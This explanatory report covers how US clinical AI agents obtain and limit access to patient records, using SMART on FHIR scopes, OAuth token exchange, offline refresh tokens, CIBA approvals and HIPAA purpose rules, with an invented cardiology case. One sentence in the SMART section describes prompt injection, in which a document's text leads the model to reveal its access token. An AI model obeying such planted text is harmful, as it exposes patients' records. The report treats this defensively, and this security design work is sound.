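# Delegated Permissions in Clinical AI Agents: Reading Records for Clinicians, Scheduling and Billing Under the Agent's Own Credentials

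## What a clinical AI agent does and whose authority it uses

A clinical AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks in a health organisation's computer systems. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent also calls tools. This means it sends a structured request to another program, for example to look up a patient or search for free appointments, and uses the result to choose its next step. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, similarly distinguishes agents, which act on decisions the model makes as they run, from traditional software, which follows rules a programmer wrote in advance.

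Clinical AI agents now summarise patient charts, answer telephones, book appointments and help with insurance paperwork in American hospitals and medical practices (provider organisations). An agent needs permission for this work because somebody is accountable for the information or money involved, and it can hold two kinds of permission at once. It may read a record on authority lent by a clinician, a licensed individual such as a doctor or nurse, and it may book and bill under its own identity. The kind of permission it is using at a given moment determines whose name belongs in the log and who can revoke that permission.

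### Records, tokens and scopes

Patient records sit in an electronic health record system, or EHR, which usually holds the appointment schedule as well. By 2024 more than 99 percent of US non-federal acute care hospitals had a certified EHR, according to a federal data brief covered in Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*; in 2008 fewer than 10 percent had fully electronic records. The largest vendor is Epic, with 43.7 percent of the acute-care market according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). What Epic allows outside software to do therefore strongly affects what an agent can do in an American hospital.

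Programs reach an EHR through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the system accepts from other software. The usual standard for health data is FHIR, which the standards body HL7 publishes. FHIR divides a record into resources of different types. A Patient resource holds a name and date of birth, an Appointment resource holds a time and the people due to attend, and an Observation resource holds a single measurement or laboratory value. To get tomorrow's clinic list, an agent queries the FHIR server for Appointment resources with tomorrow's date.

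The agent presents an access token with each request. An authorization server issues this short-lived digital credential after checking who is asking. The token carries scopes, which are labels that specify the types of data the agent can use and the operations it can perform. A token whose only scope is for reading Appointment resources lets the agent fetch the clinic list, but not cancel a visit or open a laboratory result. Most such tokens follow OAuth, a framework that lets a program use an account without holding the owner's password.

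Scopes limit what a program can do, but they do not determine whose authority it uses, so two agents with identical scopes can act under different authority.

### Impersonation, delegated permission and own credentials

The crudest arrangement is to let the agent work under a clinician's login. This is impersonation, because the EHR cannot distinguish the agent from the clinician. South objects mainly to the resulting log, which records the agent's requests as if the clinician had made them, so nobody can later determine which of them opened a chart or changed an order.

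Impersonation often occurs through software that operates the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Developers have a practical reason to build agents this way. Deans (2026) reported in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health argued at the HLTH conference in November 2026 that screen-driving software can sometimes reach more of a workflow than an API exposes. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, said that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run, and generally preferable where they exist. South treats all screen-driving agents as impersonators because they bypass the controls on APIs. That is probably too broad for a hospital, which can create a login for an agent just as it does for a new clerk. The problem arises when the agent uses someone else's login.

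Under delegated permission, the agent acts for a named clinician but remains identifiable as the agent, and the access token names both. The agent can have less access than the clinician but never more. If the hospital suspends the clinician's access, the agent should lose its delegated access too.

An agent can also have its own credentials, an identity and a set of permissions that belong to the agent rather than coming from a clinician. Amazon's appointment agent works this way in hospitals that use Epic. *Epic EHR integration*, a setup guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells the hospital's Epic administrator to configure a backend user, which is an account for the software itself, and to let it match patients, see their insurance coverage, find open slots, and book or cancel appointments. None of the functions listed in the guide retrieves a medication list or a clinical note.

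One agent can combine these arrangements. South observes that a hybrid agent can alternate between working independently and working on behalf of a user, and counts this among the unsolved problems of agent identity. The problem is partly that existing OAuth methods suit an agent that works inside one organisation while its user is present, but may not be adequate when the agent works across organisations or hours after anyone gave it an instruction. A clinical agent's chart summary stays inside the hospital, but its request for prior authorization, the approval an insurer may require before a service, goes to another company and can wait there for days.

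### Why a clinic's work divides this way

A cardiologist may open a patient's chart because she is treating that patient. A colleague with the same licence and the same rights in the EHR ordinarily should not open it. Permission to read a chart thus depends on a treatment relationship with the patient, and an agent has no such relationship of its own. If the agent reads for the cardiologist, it is natural for it to use her permission and to lose it when she stops treating the patient.

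Appointments work differently. A slot in the echocardiography laboratory belongs to the organisation, and the clerk who fills it uses the clerk's own login and isn't thought to be acting as the doctor. Billing offices submit claims in much the same way, even though each claim names the clinician who did the work. An agent that takes over these jobs is doing the clerk's work, and giving it a doctor's authority would give it far more authority than the clerk had.

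Still, the split is a design choice, and some products combine both kinds of task. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, described one in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. When a chest X-ray report recommends follow-up for an incidental finding, the AI reads the report, records the finding and can also schedule the follow-up appointment. A hospital could run the whole sequence on a doctor's delegated permission, run it under the software's own credentials, or change from one to the other at booking, and the patient would notice no difference.

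A scheduling agent sometimes needs clinical facts. In a design that AWS describes for hospitals, an "eligibility agent" checks demographics, active encounters and the timing rules for a particular procedure before a second agent telephones the patient. An Amazon executive told Healthcare Dive that a provider organisation may also want the agent to book an expensive service only after the insurer has approved it. To supply these facts, the organisation can let the scheduling agent read more of the chart, which is simple but widens its access for every patient it handles. Or it can pass along only the conclusion, for example that a scan is due in six months, which takes more engineering but avoids opening the chart to the agent.

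### What provider organisations have deployed

The number of AI agents in use depends on what counts as an agent. *KLAS Report* (Pennic, 2025) summarises December 2025 research in which KLAS, a firm that studies health care software, found only one interviewed organisation using "agentic AI". Yet MUSC Health, the health system of the Medical University of South Carolina, had assigned appointment work to a telephone agent called Emily in 2024. ASTP (2025), the federal government's health IT office, found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, with billing and scheduling the fastest-growing uses. These figures do little to show how many hospitals use agents, because a model that predicts which patients will miss a visit does not itself book anything.

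Agents have had the most freedom on the telephone. Emily had handled more than 2.2 million patient calls by July 2026, according to SoundHound AI's *MUSC Health expands use of SoundHound’s AI agent platform* (2026), and has since extended to pharmacy lines, where patients can request refills. That figure comes from the vendor and counts calls, not completed tasks. Catholic Health on Long Island offers a more telling measure, the share of calls its voice agents handled without passing them to staff. The agents began with password resets and similar requests at the patient portal's help desk, where that share was 54 percent on the first day and later 64 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times*, which recounts a conference session with the vendor. Catholic Health has since moved on to its main patient lines, which receive about 600,000 calls a year and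 where the agents' first tasks are to authenticate and route callers.

At Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, AI agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Its executives told Becker's Hospital Review that a less visible agent, which sorts IT support tickets, had had the biggest effect, handling more than 150,000 tickets in five months and saving an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Administrative uses are also ahead of clinical ones at other health systems. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said that for high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona has gone a little further, with agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but was not yet extending them beyond the departments that tried them.

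Chart reading is the exception on the clinical side, and it is already common. Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that more than 300 organisations use the record summaries written by Art, Epic's assistant for clinicians. Ergo Visit, a fuller system in which Art also helps prepare topics for an appointment, was live only at Ochsner Health in Louisiana and with five other physicians. ECU Health in North Carolina has an agent that summarises charts for the nurses who arrange patient transfers. The health system says the agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and had produced no hallucinations since its launch (HLTH, *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments*, 2026). The time saving is plausible, but the claim of no hallucinations is hard to believe without a systematic comparison of summaries and charts. Advocate Health uses a similar agent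 to brief pharmacists who are verifying medication orders, and others to automate parts of infusion scheduling.

A chart-reading agent has less autonomy than a telephone agent. It gives its text to a nurse, pharmacist or doctor, who decides what to do with it, whereas a telephone agent may complete the transaction while the patient is still on the line. The provider organisation still limits what the telephone agent can do. According to AWS's product page, *Amazon Connect Health*, the system whose Epic setup involves the backend user lets each health system choose whether the agent books directly or passes the patient's preferences to staff, and it routes clinical questions to a person. By Amazon's figures, the product has moved 630 staff hours a week at UC San Diego Health from checking callers' identities to helping them.

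Vendors' announcements run ahead of what a hospital can switch on, so the companies' own product pages are worth a close look:

- Amazon launched Connect Health on March 5, 2026. Appointment management, which AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs* still label a preview, is generally available on the newer product page. The feature that summarises a patient's history before a visit remains in preview.
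- Oracle, the other large EHR vendor in this group, describes chart summaries, draft notes and self-scheduling for patients as working features. It lists staff-side scheduling, insurance eligibility checks and the drafting of prior authorization requests only as planned.
- Epic sells Art alongside Emmie, for patients, and Penny, for billing and operations. More than 85 percent of its customers use its AI, according to Epic's *Real Results, Right Now* (2026), but with some 120 AI features on offer that figure reveals little about agents. Penny is to complete some billing work independently only "over time".

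Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic also launched Connectors in October 2026 to let its agents find information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. In 2027, Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools and data. Epic has not specified which clinical and administrative functions it will expose, Deans noted, and a standard connection is of little use to an agent if it doesn't include the function the agent needs.

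### One patient, one agent

An invented case shows how an agent uses both kinds of permission in ordinary work. Dr. Haddad is a cardiologist at a provider organisation that has its own echocardiography laboratory. Her patient Mr. Pruitt, aged 61, has a leaking mitral valve and an appointment on Tuesday morning. His chart holds reports of earlier heart scans, a medication list, recent blood results, and notes from treatment for depression some years ago. His insurer requires prior authorization for an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that shows how badly the valve leaks.

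The organisation runs one clinical AI agent. On Monday evening the agent reads Mr. Pruitt's chart and writes a one-page summary for Dr. Haddad, using permission she delegated to it. On Tuesday she examines him and orders a follow-up echocardiogram in six months. The agent then uses its own credentials to book the scan, ask the insurer for prior authorization and file the claim for Tuesday's visit. The insurer asks why Mr. Pruitt needs the scan, and the answer is in the chart that the agent read on Dr. Haddad's authority.

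## How a clinician's permission is passed to the agent

Dr. Haddad's permission reaches the agent as an access token. The standard procedure for getting one from an EHR is HL7's *SMART App Launch*, now at version 2.2.0, which adapts OAuth to health records. HL7 designed SMART for apps that a clinician or patient opens, such as a tool that graphs laboratory results, but an agent can follow the same steps. SMART only passes on permissions that the user already has. The EHR's own user management determines which records a cardiologist may open.

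### A launch from inside the EHR

The provider organisation first registers the agent with the EHR's authorization server. The server gives the agent a client ID and keeps a list of the exact web addresses it may use during a launch. On Monday evening, with Dr. Haddad still at her desk, a launch runs as follows:

1. Dr. Haddad logs in to the EHR and opens Mr. Pruitt's chart. The agent never handles her password.
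2. She starts the agent from a button in the chart. The EHR opens the agent's launch address in a browser window and passes along the address of the FHIR server and a launch identifier, a meaningless string that stands for this session and this chart.
3. The agent looks up the authorization server's address in a public configuration file. It sends the browser there with its client ID, the launch identifier, the scopes it needs and a scrambled version of a secret it has just made up.
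4. The authorization server checks the request against the organisation's rules and may ask Dr. Haddad to approve it on screen. If the request passes, the server returns an authorization code through the browser. The code usually expires within about a minute.
5. The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server, this time with the unscrambled secret, and receives an access token in return. An agent that runs on a secure server must also prove its own identity here. The reply lists the scopes the server actually granted, which may differ from those the agent requested, and identifies Mr. Pruitt as the patient in context.
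6. The agent attaches the token to a FHIR request, for example for Mr. Pruitt's blood results. The FHIR server checks that the token is still valid, that it is meant for this server and that its scopes cover the request.

The authorization server sends a code through the browser before issuing the token because other software might copy what passes through the browser. A copied code is useless without the agent's secret, but the access token is a bearer token, meaning that it works for whoever presents it. HL7 advises that access tokens last no more than one hour.

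*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth. It adds a precaution specific to agents by barring the language model from ever having access to the agent's credentials. The ordinary program around the model holds the token and attaches it to requests. Otherwise, a prompt injection, which is text in a document that the model wrongly treats as instructions, could get the model to reveal the token.

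A launch ties the agent to the patient whose chart is open at that moment. If Dr. Haddad opens another chart while the agent is working, the agent's token still points to Mr. Pruitt, and his summary could appear next to someone else's record. HL7 has a separate standard, FHIRcast, for keeping open charts synchronised. In SMART itself, the EHR can have an app display a banner identifying the patient, which at least gives the doctor a chance to notice the mismatch.

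### Patient, user and system scopes

A SMART scope consists of a prefix that determines whose data it covers, a FHIR resource type, and letters for the permitted operations: c for create, r for read, u for update, d for delete and s for search. For example, patient/Observation.rs lets the agent read and search one patient's measurements and laboratory results but not add to them.

| Prefix | Data it covers | Example in Dr. Haddad's clinic |
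|---|---|---|
| patient/ | The one patient in the launch context | Summarising Mr. Pruitt's chart |
| user/ | Any patient's data that the logged-in clinician may access | Checking for new results across Dr. Haddad's patients |
| system/ | Data the organisation has opened to the software itself, with no user involved | Booking an echocardiogram under the agent's own credentials |

An organisation can narrow a scope with a search condition, for instance to observations in the laboratory category. HL7 has not yet settled which conditions every EHR should support, so an organisation has to check which ones its own system can enforce. An asterisk in place of the resource type widens the scope to every type the server offers now or adds later. If a hospital grants patient/*.rs today and its server adds genetic data next year, the agent could read that data too.

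HL7 describes the scope user/*.cruds as full access, but only within the user's own permissions, so Dr. Haddad's agent can't use it to open a record that she can't open herself.

### Naming the clinician and the agent in one token

SMART leaves the format of the access token to the organisation that issues it, so the standard does not require a token to show that an agent is acting for Dr. Haddad. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), the IETF standard RFC 8693, defines a way to show this.

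In a token exchange, a program sends a credential to an authorization server and gets back a different one, often with narrower scopes or for another service. The agent can send both a subject token, which represents Dr. Haddad, and an actor token, which represents the agent. If both are valid and local policy allows it, the server can issue a composite token that identifies them both. If the agent sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation, because the new token identifies Dr. Haddad alone. This is still safer than sharing a password, because the server can limit the token's scope and lifetime.

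Decoded, a composite token for Monday evening might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "hospital-authorization-server",
  "sub": "dr-haddad",
  "act": { "sub": "chart-agent" },
  "aud": "hospital-fhir-server",
  "scope": "patient/Patient.r patient/Observation.rs patient/DiagnosticReport.rs patient/MedicationRequest.rs",
  "patient": "pruitt-4471",
  "iat": 1796684400,
  "exp": 1796685000
}
```

This is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of labelled statements, or claims, that the issuer usually signs so that any alteration can be detected. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, whose rights the token draws on, and "act" identifies the actor, who uses those rights. The "aud" claim restricts the token to one server. The last two claims give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, ten minutes apart. SMART normally delivers the patient's identifier alongside the token, but this example includes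 it in the token to show everything the FHIR server must check.

The authorization server needs a basis for accepting this pairing, or any registered program could request to act for any doctor. Jones et al. provide the "may_act" claim for this purpose. Dr. Haddad's token can include a "may_act" claim that identifies chart-agent as eligible to act for her, and the server compares this claim with the actor token before it issues anything. The separate "act" claim records that someone is now acting for her.

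Delegation gets harder to control when one agent passes work to another. Suppose chart-agent hands the blood results to a second program, lab-summariser. Another exchange can produce a token whose "act" claim identifies lab-summariser as the current actor, with chart-agent nested inside as a prior one. Under Jones et al.'s rules, the FHIR server must base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and treat prior actors as "informational only". The server therefore cannot refuse a request on the ground that chart-agent was barred from that kind of record. To preserve chart-agent's limits, the authorization server has to issue the second token without any scope that chart-agent lacked.

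Token exchange also does not tightly link the new token to the old one, so ending Dr. Haddad's session does not by itself cancel a token the agent has already obtained by exchange. This is a good reason to keep such tokens short-lived.

Kasselman and colleagues use a simpler way to identify both the user and the agent in a token. They keep the user in "sub" and put the agent in "client_id", the claim for the program that requested the token. A sample token in Oracle's developer guide, *Authorization Framework*, is similar, with the user in "sub", the app in "azp", and no "act" claim. This is enough to tell the doctor and agent apart when one agent works directly for one doctor. It works less well if a vendor runs several agents under a single registration, or if work passes from agent to agent, because "client_id" can identify only one program.

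### What the agent may do with the token

The agent's effective permission is an intersection:

effective permission = clinician's rights ∩ granted scopes ∩ agent's own limits ∩ patient in context

Each term is a set of possible requests, such as reading a particular laboratory result, and the agent may make only requests that are in all four sets. The clinician's rights come from the EHR's user management, the scopes from the authorization server, and the patient from the launch. The organisation sets the agent's own limits, which SMART does not define. For example, a hospital might bar its chart agent from reading psychotherapy notes, whoever is using it.

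Suppose the agent requests Mr. Pruitt's latest potassium result for Dr. Haddad. The FHIR server returns it because Dr. Haddad is treating Mr. Pruitt and may read it, the token includes the patient/Observation.rs scope, the hospital allows the agent to read laboratory results, and the result belongs to the patient in context.

Suppose the agent notices that the medication list still shows a course of antibiotics that ended in the spring, and tries to mark the prescription as completed. Dr. Haddad is allowed to make that change, and the patient is the right one. But the token's medication scope ends in "rs", without the "u" for update, so the server rejects the request with a "403 Forbidden" error. The agent can still mention the old prescription in its summary and leave the correction to her.

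HL7 also allows a server to refuse less visibly, by answering a search with an ordinary success code and leaving out the results the user isn't permitted to see. An app that displays results in a table would show fewer rows, but a language model might write that the patient has no history of a condition when the server has withheld the relevant entry. It is safer to write in a summary that the agent found no such entry among the records available to it.

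The intersection covers the agent's requests to the EHR, but not what happens to the data afterwards. In their literature survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that access to a document need not include authority to send it to someone else. For example, a token that lets the agent read Mr. Pruitt's last scan report does not determine whether the agent may forward it to his insurer.

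### Shared passwords and agents on the clinician's screen

A hospital can avoid this work by giving the agent Dr. Haddad's password or letting it use a browser where she is already logged in. Only Dr. Haddad's own rights then limit the agent. No scopes apply, the session is not tied to Mr. Pruitt, and the EHR cannot apply special limits to the agent because it cannot distinguish the agent from the doctor. An agent that needed one potassium result could also change prescriptions and open any patient's chart that she can open.

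The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, submitted to the US standards agency in March 2026, ranks credential sharing between people and agents as the most pressing security threat from AI agents, ahead of any new technical attack. It counts passwords, API keys, OAuth tokens and the session cookies that keep a browser logged in as shared credentials. Members of the drafting group had seen private equity firms run AI assistants on partners' logins to review merger documents. They also described insurance companies whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters.

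These members' reports don't count how often this happens. They are good evidence that people share credentials with agents even in high-stakes work, but weaker evidence that this is the greatest threat. The Foundation's argument about security monitoring is convincing even without that count. Rate limits and alarms for unusual behaviour rely on each login belonging to one person with fairly steady habits. If an agent opens charts all night under Dr. Haddad's login, the hospital will find it harder to notice a thief who does the same.

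*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that reveal nothing about its limitations. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it access to every record, including a video assessment with a specialist's recorded comments. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information. The physician overlooks the caveat.

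To fix this, South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation. The service that an agent contacts should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. They would build this on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the related standard for logging in, by adding credentials that can also describe what an agent can and cannot do. In the telemedicine case, the portal could then have flagged the video for human review, but only if it had a rule for text-only agents. Zhou and Zhang similarly argue that such schemes in general provide information for a decision, and that the service still has to enforce the limits.

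Agents that operate the screen are harder to fit into this arrangement. An agent on a clinician's own computer inherits any browser sessions open there. The OpenID Foundation recommends that such an agent log in to the organisation's systems under its own identity and receive short-lived tokens for the task at hand. Where the EHR offers no API for the task, the agent can still have its own screen login. But reducing Dr. Haddad's rights does not reduce that login's rights, so an administrator has to keep the two matched by hand.

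### When the clinician has gone home

The clinician must be present for a launch, and the resulting access token soon expires. Oracle's access tokens last 570 seconds, just under ten minutes. To prepare Tuesday's summaries after Dr. Haddad leaves on Monday, the agent needs a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can trade for new access tokens.

SMART has two scopes that let the agent renew its access. With online_access, the agent can renew for as long as the clinician stays logged in, though HL7 still classes support for this scope as experimental. With offline_access, the agent can keep renewing after the clinician logs out. The agent cannot gain new permissions by renewing under either scope.

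Oracle's offline access continues until Dr. Haddad or an administrator ends it, she loses her own access, the organisation cuts off the app, or three months pass without use. An agent that runs every evening will never reach the three-month limit, so in practice the permission lasts until somebody acts. The OpenID Foundation's contributors had seen organisations using other systems store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents. They object that this turns a temporary credential into a permanent key, and recommend that most agent tokens expire within minutes. Oracle's design is better than a four-month access token because the agent has to return to the authorization server every ten minutes and the server can refuse, though the refresh token is still well worth stealing.

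Working offline also makes it harder to limit the agent to the right patients. A launch with patient/ scopes covers one patient, and Dr. Haddad may have 18 on Tuesday. She could launch the agent 18 times before going home, but no busy doctor will keep doing that. Or the hospital could grant user/ scopes and restrict the agent to Tuesday's patients itself, for instance with a program that checks each request against the appointment list. This is more practical, but the hospital has to build and maintain a check that the EHR would otherwise provide through the launch.

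Some requests should wait for a person's approval. Suppose at nine in the evening the agent finds a reference to a genetic test in one of Mr. Pruitt's scan reports, and its scopes do not cover the result. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, or CIBA (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), describes how the agent can request access. The agent contacts the authorization server directly, not through Dr. Haddad's browser. The server sends a request to her phone, where she confirms her identity and approves or declines. If she approves, the agent receives a token for the additional data.

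Kasselman and colleagues recommend CIBA for this kind of approval. They say that clicking "Allow" in the agent's own window is not authorization by itself, because the authorization server has to turn the user's consent into a grant that other systems can verify. They also acknowledge that only the client can start the CIBA process, which fits poorly when the need for approval arises halfway through a task. A doctor who receives six such requests over dinner may also approve the last few without reading them.

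### Records at another organisation

Mr. Pruitt had one of his earlier heart scans at a hospital across town, where Dr. Haddad has no account. A SMART launch in her own EHR does not give the agent access to that hospital's records. The Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026) proposes a way to handle this kind of request. It is a draft dated August 5 that its developers hope to bring to HL7 for standardisation. A Permission Ticket is a signed JWT that a program can exchange for an access token at another organisation without a user logging in there.

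The issuer of a ticket checks the facts in advance, including the patient's identity, the requester's authority and the legal basis for access, and then signs the result. The ticket has these main parts:

- The subject is the patient. The ticket includes details such as name and date of birth, which the receiving organisation (the data holder) must match to exactly one local record. If it finds none, or more than one, it must reject the request.
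- The requester is the person or organisation for whom the issuer made the grant, such as a relative or an insurer. A patient who asks for their own records needs no separate requester.
- The access section sets the limits, for example to certain scopes or a certain period of care. A data holder that cannot enforce one of these limits must reject the ticket, because ignoring a limit would release more than the issuer intended.
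- The binding restricts the ticket to one client, meaning one program, which proves itself with a cryptographic key or with an identity that a trust framework recognises. A trust framework is a group of organisations that accept common rules. Some ticket types require a binding and others leave it optional.

To redeem a ticket, the client proves its own identity and submits the ticket as the subject token in a token exchange. The data holder verifies the signature, the expiry date and any binding, and checks that it trusts this issuer for this type of ticket. It then grants access only within the scopes that the client requested and is eligible for, and only as far as the ticket's limits, the rules for the ticket type and the data holder's own policy all allow. Dr. Haddad's rights in her own EHR don't affect the access granted. The hospital across town has to rely on the issuer's statement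 about who is asking and on its own policy for such requesters.

The binding protects the ticket but not the access token the client exchanges it for, which is an ordinary bearer token. A client can also reuse the ticket until it expires. Argonaut suggests that tickets last one to four hours for interactive use and up to a year, with a way to revoke them, for standing permission.

Dr. Haddad's agent could not use the current draft for this, because its four ticket types cover only patients, people whom patients have authorised, and two kinds of request from insurers. Even with a suitable type, the agent might be refused. The draft does not distinguish autonomous programs from those that people operate, and it leaves each data holder or trust framework to decide whether to admit AI agents, so one hospital could accept the agent and another refuse it. The draft also does not yet use the actor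 token from token exchange, though Argonaut mentions it as a possibility for later versions.

### Standards, drafts and current EHRs

Token exchange and CIBA are finished standards. The IETF's work on agents that act for users is still in drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

The proposal closest to Dr. Haddad's situation, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have let a program specify in its authorization request which agent would receive the permission, so that the user consented to that agent in particular. Dissanayaka and Senarath last revised this draft in August 2025, and it expired on February 26, 2026. The IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads adopted another draft, by Kasselman and colleagues, and a working-group draft has since replaced the July 2026 version, according to the IETF's record. Kasselman and colleagues'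 draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol, which should make it easier to put into practice.

Other drafts address gaps in the "act" claim. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to write the claim across token types. That version of the draft was due to expire on November 1. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and checking the sequence of actors when work passes through several programs. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines delegation across several agents with evidence of the user's consent. Until the IETF agrees on a standard, two products that support delegation can still record it differently.

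EHR vendors document the older parts of this process. Oracle supports SMART versions 1.0 and 2.0, online and offline refresh tokens, and system accounts for software that works without a user. It does not accept wildcard scopes, so a developer must list every type of data the agent needs. ModMed, another EHR vendor, also offers the SMART launch with an authorization code and the scrambled secret, according to its *Authorization endpoint (authorization_code)* page.

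A hospital can therefore give an agent narrow, short-lived access on a clinician's behalf with methods that vendors already document. Its EHR may not also produce an "act" claim or send approval requests to a doctor's phone, since SMART requires neither. The hospital could add both by placing a gateway between the agent and the EHR. The gateway would check the composite token and then present an ordinary SMART token to the EHR. The EHR's log would then show only the names in the SMART token, so the hospital would need the gateway's records to find out which agent made the request.

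## Which records the agent may read, and for what purpose

Even with a valid access token, whether the agent may lawfully read a record depends on its purpose. Suppose the agent opens Mr. Pruitt's blood results on Monday to prepare for his visit, and again on Thursday to add him to a patient list that a drug company is paying for. The token's scopes could be the same on both days. The first reading is part of ordinary care, but the second is unlawful unless Mr. Pruitt has authorized it in writing.

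The main law here is the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It binds health insurers and nearly all provider organisations, known in the rule as covered entities.

### Treatment, payment and operations

The Privacy Rule lets a provider organisation use and share health information without the patient's written authorization for three main purposes:

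- Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing care, including consultations and referrals between providers.
- Payment covers billing, checking a patient's insurance and seeking prior authorization.
- Health care operations are the work of running the organisation, such as quality reviews, staff training and audits.

The purpose depends on the task, not on how clinical the information is. When the insurer asks why Mr. Pruitt needs an echocardiogram, answering is a payment activity even though the answer is medical.

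SMART scopes have no field for the purpose of access. A token that allows the agent to read laboratory results works for both a treatment summary and an insurance form, so the organisation itself has to tie each of the agent's tasks to a purpose.

### The minimum necessary rule

For many uses and disclosures, a covered entity must make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The exemption for treatment is narrower than people often say. 45 CFR 164.502(b) exempts "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment", and a disclosure sends information outside the organisation. The exemption therefore covers Dr. Haddad's request for an old scan report from the hospital across town, and that hospital's reply, but not the use of records inside her own organisation.

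The organisation must set internal access by role, identifying which members of its workforce need health information, which categories they need and under what conditions, and then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. This rarely restricts a cardiologist's access, because guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) allows a policy that opens the entire record to doctors and nurses involved in treatment, as long as the policy says so explicitly and gives a justification.

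| What the agent does | Purpose | Minimum necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises Mr. Pruitt's chart for Dr. Haddad | Treatment, inside the organisation | Applies through the role policy, which may allow the whole chart |
| Requests his old scan report from another hospital | Treatment, request by a provider | Does not apply |
| Sends the insurer evidence for prior authorization | Payment | Applies |
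| Reviews a year of scans to check the laboratory's quality | Operations | Applies |

HIPAA lets the organisation use information it gathered for treatment to get paid, but limits how much it can use. Where the minimum necessary rule applies, the organisation may not use or send an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. The insurer probably needs Mr. Pruitt's diagnosis, his last scan report and Dr. Haddad's reason for ordering another. It does not need the notes on his depression. The one-page summary that the agent wrote on Monday may mention his depression, and an agent trying to complete a form quickly would attach that summary.

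The insurer is also a covered entity, so it must limit its own request, and the organisation may rely on that request when that is reasonable. An agent can easily follow a request for "the most recent echocardiogram report", but it should refer a request for "all supporting records" to a person.

Running the authorization request as a separate task is safer if that task starts without Monday's chart in the model's context and fetches only the documents on a payment list. Narrower scopes alone won't help if the full chart is still in the model's context.

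In January 2021, HHS proposed loosening the rule by exempting disclosures to, and requests by, insurers and providers for coordinating an individual patient's care. A final rule was expected in August 2026, but changes to the Privacy Rule were still pending on November 20, according to *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), an alert by the law firm Holland & Knight on Legal 500. The proposed exemption would not have covered an ordinary prior authorization request, which is a payment activity.

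### The vendor is a business associate

HIPAA defines the workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons who work under the organisation's direct control. A "person" is a human being or a legal entity such as a company. Software is neither, so giving an agent a staff account and a job title does not make it part of the workforce. The hospital must also train its workforce in privacy and discipline those who break the rules, and neither duty makes sense for a program. A hospital should still write a role policy for its agent, but the policy limits a tool that the hospital's people use.

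The agent's vendor is usually a business associate, meaning an outside party that handles health information on behalf of a covered entity such as a hospital. The vendor needs a written agreement with the hospital before it receives any of that information. If the vendor sends the chart to another company's language model, that company becomes a business associate too. HHS also treats a cloud host as a business associate, even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. If the hospital runs the whole agent on its own computers, with no outside access, the agent involves no business associate. A doctor who pastes a chart into a consumer chatbot has sent it to a company that has no such agreement with the hospital.

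A business associate may use patient information only as its agreement allows and, with narrow exceptions, only in ways the hospital itself could. Dr. Haddad's permission to read Mr. Pruitt's chart does not give the vendor the right to use that chart to train a product for other customers.

The vendor is also not a health care provider, so the treatment exemption, on its plain wording, does not cover what the hospital sends to the vendor, even when a doctor asked the question. If the doctor wants one potassium result, the hospital would find it hard to justify copying the whole chart to the vendor's servers.

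### Limits that a broad scope misses

With a user/ scope, the agent can open any chart Dr. Haddad can, and in many hospitals that covers far more patients than she treats. Hospitals allow such broad access because a doctor may have to see an unfamiliar patient at short notice, and they check the logs afterwards for snooping. This works tolerably with people, who read slowly and fear losing their jobs. An agent could open thousands of charts before anyone reviewed the first access, so the organisation should check each request against appointments, referrals and ward lists before releasing the data.

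Some charts have an extra barrier, for instance because the patient works at the hospital. A clinician can "break the glass" by entering a reason, and the EHR then opens the chart and flags the access for review. Having to write a reason makes the clinician stop and take responsibility. That purpose is lost if a language model writes the reason, because it can produce a plausible one instantly. Hospitals should reserve the override for people and let the agent read such a chart only after the clinician has opened it.

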